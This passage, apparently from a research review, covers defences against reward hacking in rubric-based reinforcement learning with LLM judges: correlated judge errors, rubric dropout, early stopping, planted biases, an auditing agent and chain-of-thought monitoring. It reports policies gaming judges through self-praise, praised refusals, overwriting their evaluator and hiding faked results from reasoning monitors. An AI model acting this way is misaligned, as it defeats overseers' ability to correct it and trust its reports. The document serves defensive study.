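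Taking the minimum score also rejects more good work. Suppose three evaluators give yes-or-no verdicts with independent errors, and each accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Requiring all three to accept cuts the false positive rate to 0.8% but raises the false negative rate to 27%. A majority vote gives 10.4% false positives and 2.8% false negatives. The stricter rule makes more sense on hard tasks, where undeserved rewards do the most damage.

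Two teams tested ensembles of reward models in 2023. Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles help against overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Developers also have to train and run the extra reward models, as Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout*.

Language-model judges need no extra training, so a panel of them is easier to assemble. The difficulty is that their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of those people. If *k* judges have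 an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth

effective number of judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets and a test of preferences between answers, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but identifying that judge requires correct labels. Choosing one judge per family didn't help, and asking the judges to reason first made their errors more alike. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by error rates estimated from the votes,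 closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

These items were deliberately ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people rejected. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open judges were worth 3.51. In that study, two judges trained with GRPO from the same model, differing only in random seed, had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

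For training, whether some answers fool every judge matters more than the judges' average correlation. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If judges overlap as much on a policy's answers, the policy has many shared errors to exploit even under the minimum rule. Shared errors could also mislead panels that only check a run, such as the three models that Mahmoud and colleagues used. Gupta and Joshi mention a method of combining votes that allows for shared causes of error and resisted two known trick phrases. However, nobody in their survey had tested this or any other method of combining judges' votes inside reinforcement learning.

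### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, tried to make a single judge harder to exploit. Their method, rubric dropout, removes a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria at each step, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. It is named after dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training so that the network can't depend on any one part. All the answers to a prompt must be scored on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares their scores with each other.

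Suppose two answers each beat the rest of their group by 10 points, one through a single criterion worth 10 and the other through ten criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, the first answer's lead is 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, while the second's is usually between 3 and 7. Both leads average 5, so dropout doesn't change which behaviour training favours on average. But it makes the reward for relying on one criterion much noisier, which may slow the policy in learning to do so. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

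They trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 16 answers per prompt. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the policy on separate questions with their own rubrics. The late scores in the table are averages over steps 400 to 600:

| Policy and subject | Best score, no dropout | Late score, no dropout | Late score, 30% dropout | Late score, 50% dropout |
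|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduced the decline in most cases and never lowered the late score, but it didn't stop the decline. In science, the 8B policy still lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600 with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. The share of criteria that the judge wrongly credited fell from 37.3% to 29.5% in science and from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine.

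The gains in medicine are small enough to be noise. Almost every result comes from a single run, but the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout had two runs, which scored 26.2 and 23.1. The policy without dropout scored 23.2. The gains in science look more reliable, particularly for the largest policy, which improved by more than six points at both dropout rates.

A rubric may also contain several versions of the same criterion. One medical rubric, about an elbow injury in small children, has three criteria about the age after which the injury becomes rare, including one that requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". If dropout removes each criterion independently half the time, it removes all three together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a whole. They report higher late scores than with ordinary dropout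 in all six settings, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain is doubtful because it compares the second runs of the 4B medical policy, and in the first runs grouping scored 1.1 points lower.

Removing too much of the rubric lowers the score. In medicine, 60% dropout gave a late score of 27.7, slightly below the score without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most did even worse, at 27.0. Because Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded with rubrics, these experiments can't detect the kind of harm that Mahmoud and colleagues found when judges graded without them.

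### When to stop

Stopping training early may be a simpler remedy than dropout. In every row of the table, the policy trained without dropout scored higher at its best checkpoint than either dropout policy did late in training. Stopping the 8B science run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, ten points higher than the run with 50% dropout had by the end. This comparison slightly favors early stopping, because the highest of about 30 noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate, but noise is unlikely to explain a ten-point difference.

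It is hard to tell when the peak has come. It came near step 240 in medicine and step 200 in science, and in other experiments with judges exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, so no fixed number of steps works for every run. The training judge's score doesn't show the peak because it keeps rising. A limit on KL divergence would stop the policy at a set distance from where it started (the KL penalty has much the same effect), but someone still has to choose the distance.

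The most direct way to detect exploitation is to have a stronger judge grade the policy's answers to a fixed set of questions separate from the training questions. This is practical because the stronger judge runs only occasionally, while the training judge has to score every attempt. Developers can recognize a peak in the stronger judge's score only after the score has fallen for a while, so they have to save checkpoints and go back to the best one. The method fails if the exploit also fools the stronger judge, as it did for the policy that refused requests and praised its own refusals.

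The self-internalisation gap takes fewer resources to measure, though researchers have tested it as a signal only in hindsight. The variety of the policy's outputs might be another such signal. One measure of variety is entropy, which is higher when the next token is less predictable. In science, Yang and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.295 without dropout and 0.347 with it, and late in training, all of the answers from the policy without dropout ran up to the length limit. But a policy can also become more predictable because it has learned the task, and Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy as a sign of healthy training.

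Stopping early also gives up whatever the policy could still have learned. Where an exact check exists, using it on some training steps can be better, because the policy can then keep improving.

### Planting known biases in a judge

To study how exploitation begins, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge biases that they had chosen themselves. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against its rubric. A second copy checked for one particular feature, and the policy received

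reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0)

The policy, Qwen3-4B, was trained only on the total of the two parts, but the researchers tracked each part separately, so they could see the rubric score stall or fall while the total rose. To check that the rubric score was a fair reference, two researchers graded answers from 24 points in training. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

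They tested four biases: a preference for certain words, for a rigid three-part format, for warm or reassuring phrases, and for answers that praise themselves. They planted each one in two settings, general instructions and medical questions, which makes eight runs. They dated the start of exploitation to the step where the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature both passed a threshold. Because any threshold is arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and took the most common result. The table also gives the range:

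| Training prompts | Planted preference | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Warm phrases | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| Medical | Certain words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
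| Instructions | Warm phrases | Never | Not given |
| Medical | Three-part format | Never | Not given |

The odds ratio compares how often good and bad answers had the feature during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in bad answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy finds a bias sooner when the feature tends to accompany good work, because training then reinforces both. This fits the arithmetic experiments, where phrases from better-than-average answers also had an advantage. But there were only six runs, and the size of the bonus also matters. When it was raised from 0.3 to 1.0, the policy exploited certain words in medical answers at step 70 instead of step 133. The researchers think the policy never exploited two of the biases because it so rarely wrote the features by itself, and that longer training might have changed this.

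Once exploitation began, the share of answers with the feature usually grew by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the format, which was also the hardest feature for the policy to produce. When asked directly, the policy produced it 66% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features.

The biases that took longest to appear did the most damage. Training without a planted bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but the self-praise run ended at 36.1. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, training without the bias raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while the self-praise run ended at 23.7. A benchmark can easily miss this problem if its judge has preferences similar to the training evaluator's; on Arena-Hard, the policy that had learned self-praise from general instructions scored 10.5, slightly above its original 10.3.

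### An agent that audits the run

Developers of a real judge don't know its biases and can't split its score in two. Wang and colleagues therefore built an auditing agent that works from the contents of an ordinary training log: the step, the prompt, the rubric, the policy's answer and its overall score. The agent can read answers from any step, run statistics, write its own programs and keep notes on its hypotheses. In successful cases, it compared early answers with late ones, guessed what the policy had started doing, measured how common this was at several steps, and then searched the period when it became more common.

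The agent flagged all six exploited runs. Its estimates of the step at which exploitation began were off by a total of 120 steps. The format run accounted for 82 of those, but exploitation grew gradually in that run and the estimate still fell within the reference range. An audit used about 1.7 million tokens and cost roughly five cents. General-purpose coding agents given the same data also flagged all six runs, but their total errors were larger, at 198 to 420 steps.

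A simpler monitor did much worse, missing three of the six runs even though it could also read the policy's reasoning. It looked at three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. A warm closing phrase looks innocent in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when it spreads to most answers.

The researchers report results only for runs with exploitation, which is the main gap in this evidence. An agent that raised an alarm every time would also have flagged six out of six, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The two runs in which the policy never exploited the bias would have been an obvious test. The agent's explanations were also unreliable. In the run with warm phrases, for example, it blamed padding or excessive length, so some of its alarms may have been right for the wrong reason. It also examined complete logs after training had ended. During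 a run, it would have no late answers to compare with early ones, and might recognise the change only once it was well advanced.

Exploits that depend on meaning are probably harder to detect than repeated words. Gupta and Joshi cite a detector for cheating by coding agents whose score rose from 0.45 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect, when it could compare ten attempts at once. On exploits that depended on meaning, it scored between 0 and 0.4.

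Another method uses the policy's internal activations to detect cheating. Researchers found a direction in a small model's activations that tracked cheating on programming problems, and reduced the advantage of attempts that scored high on it. Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% of attempts, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. The method requires access to the policy's activations, and the researchers tested it on only one exploit, in which the policy overwrote the program that evaluated it.

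### Keeping the reasoning away from the grader

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Showing it to the judge might make exploitation easier to catch, since a policy may write that it plans to fake a result. However, OpenAI tries to avoid rewarding or punishing what the policy writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* calls chain-of-thought monitors a key defence against misaligned agents, and says the company avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning so that these monitors keep working.

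If the judge reads the policy's reasoning, training can teach the policy to hide its cheating. Suppose two of sixteen attempts at a task fake the result, and only one of the two discloses this in its reasoning. If the judge can't detect the fakes from the finished work but does read the reasoning, it gives the disclosed fake a low score and the undisclosed one a high score. GRPO then makes undisclosed faking more likely, and a monitor that reads the reasoning will find nothing wrong. If the judge sees only the finished work, both fakes get the same undeserved reward, but the reasoning is more likely to remain honest enough for a separate monitor to notice the faking.

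Such a monitor must therefore not affect the reward. Developers can stop a run or repair the evaluator in response to its alarms, but if they use the alarms as a penalty, they recreate the problem. A judge that doesn't see the reasoning can't tell a sound argument from a lucky guess. Withholding the reasoning is also only partial protection, because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training on one can change the other.

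In May 2026, OpenAI announced that some graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought during training that affected released models. It fixed the affected reward set-ups and found no clear evidence that the models had become less monitorable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as deception. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, written by researchers outside OpenAI, mostly agrees with the company's analysis. The result is reassuring about limited, accidental exposure, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if developers deliberately penalised bad reasoning throughout training.

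### What researchers have tested

Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every remedy against only one kind of error. Just seven studies in their survey tested a defence against exploitable false positives in reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models.

| Measure | Kind of error tested | Where tested |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring exposure beforehand | Known patterns that fool judges | Inside training |
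| Fine-tuning the judge on strings that fool it | Approval of empty answers | Inside training, one policy and judge |
| Ensemble of reward models | Overoptimisation | Inside training |
| Panel of language-model judges | Shared wrong verdicts | Offline only |
| Rubric dropout | Undeserved credit from a weak judge | Inside training |
| Stopping at a stronger judge's peak | Undeserved credit from a weak judge | Training runs, in hindsight |
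| Occasional exact checks | Near misses and trigger words | Inside training |
| Auditing agent | Four planted biases | Offline, on complete logs |
| Discounting attempts by internal activity | Overwriting the evaluator | Inside training, one exploit |
| Hiding the chain of thought | Loss of honest reasoning, not a scoring error | Analysis of accidental lapses in training |
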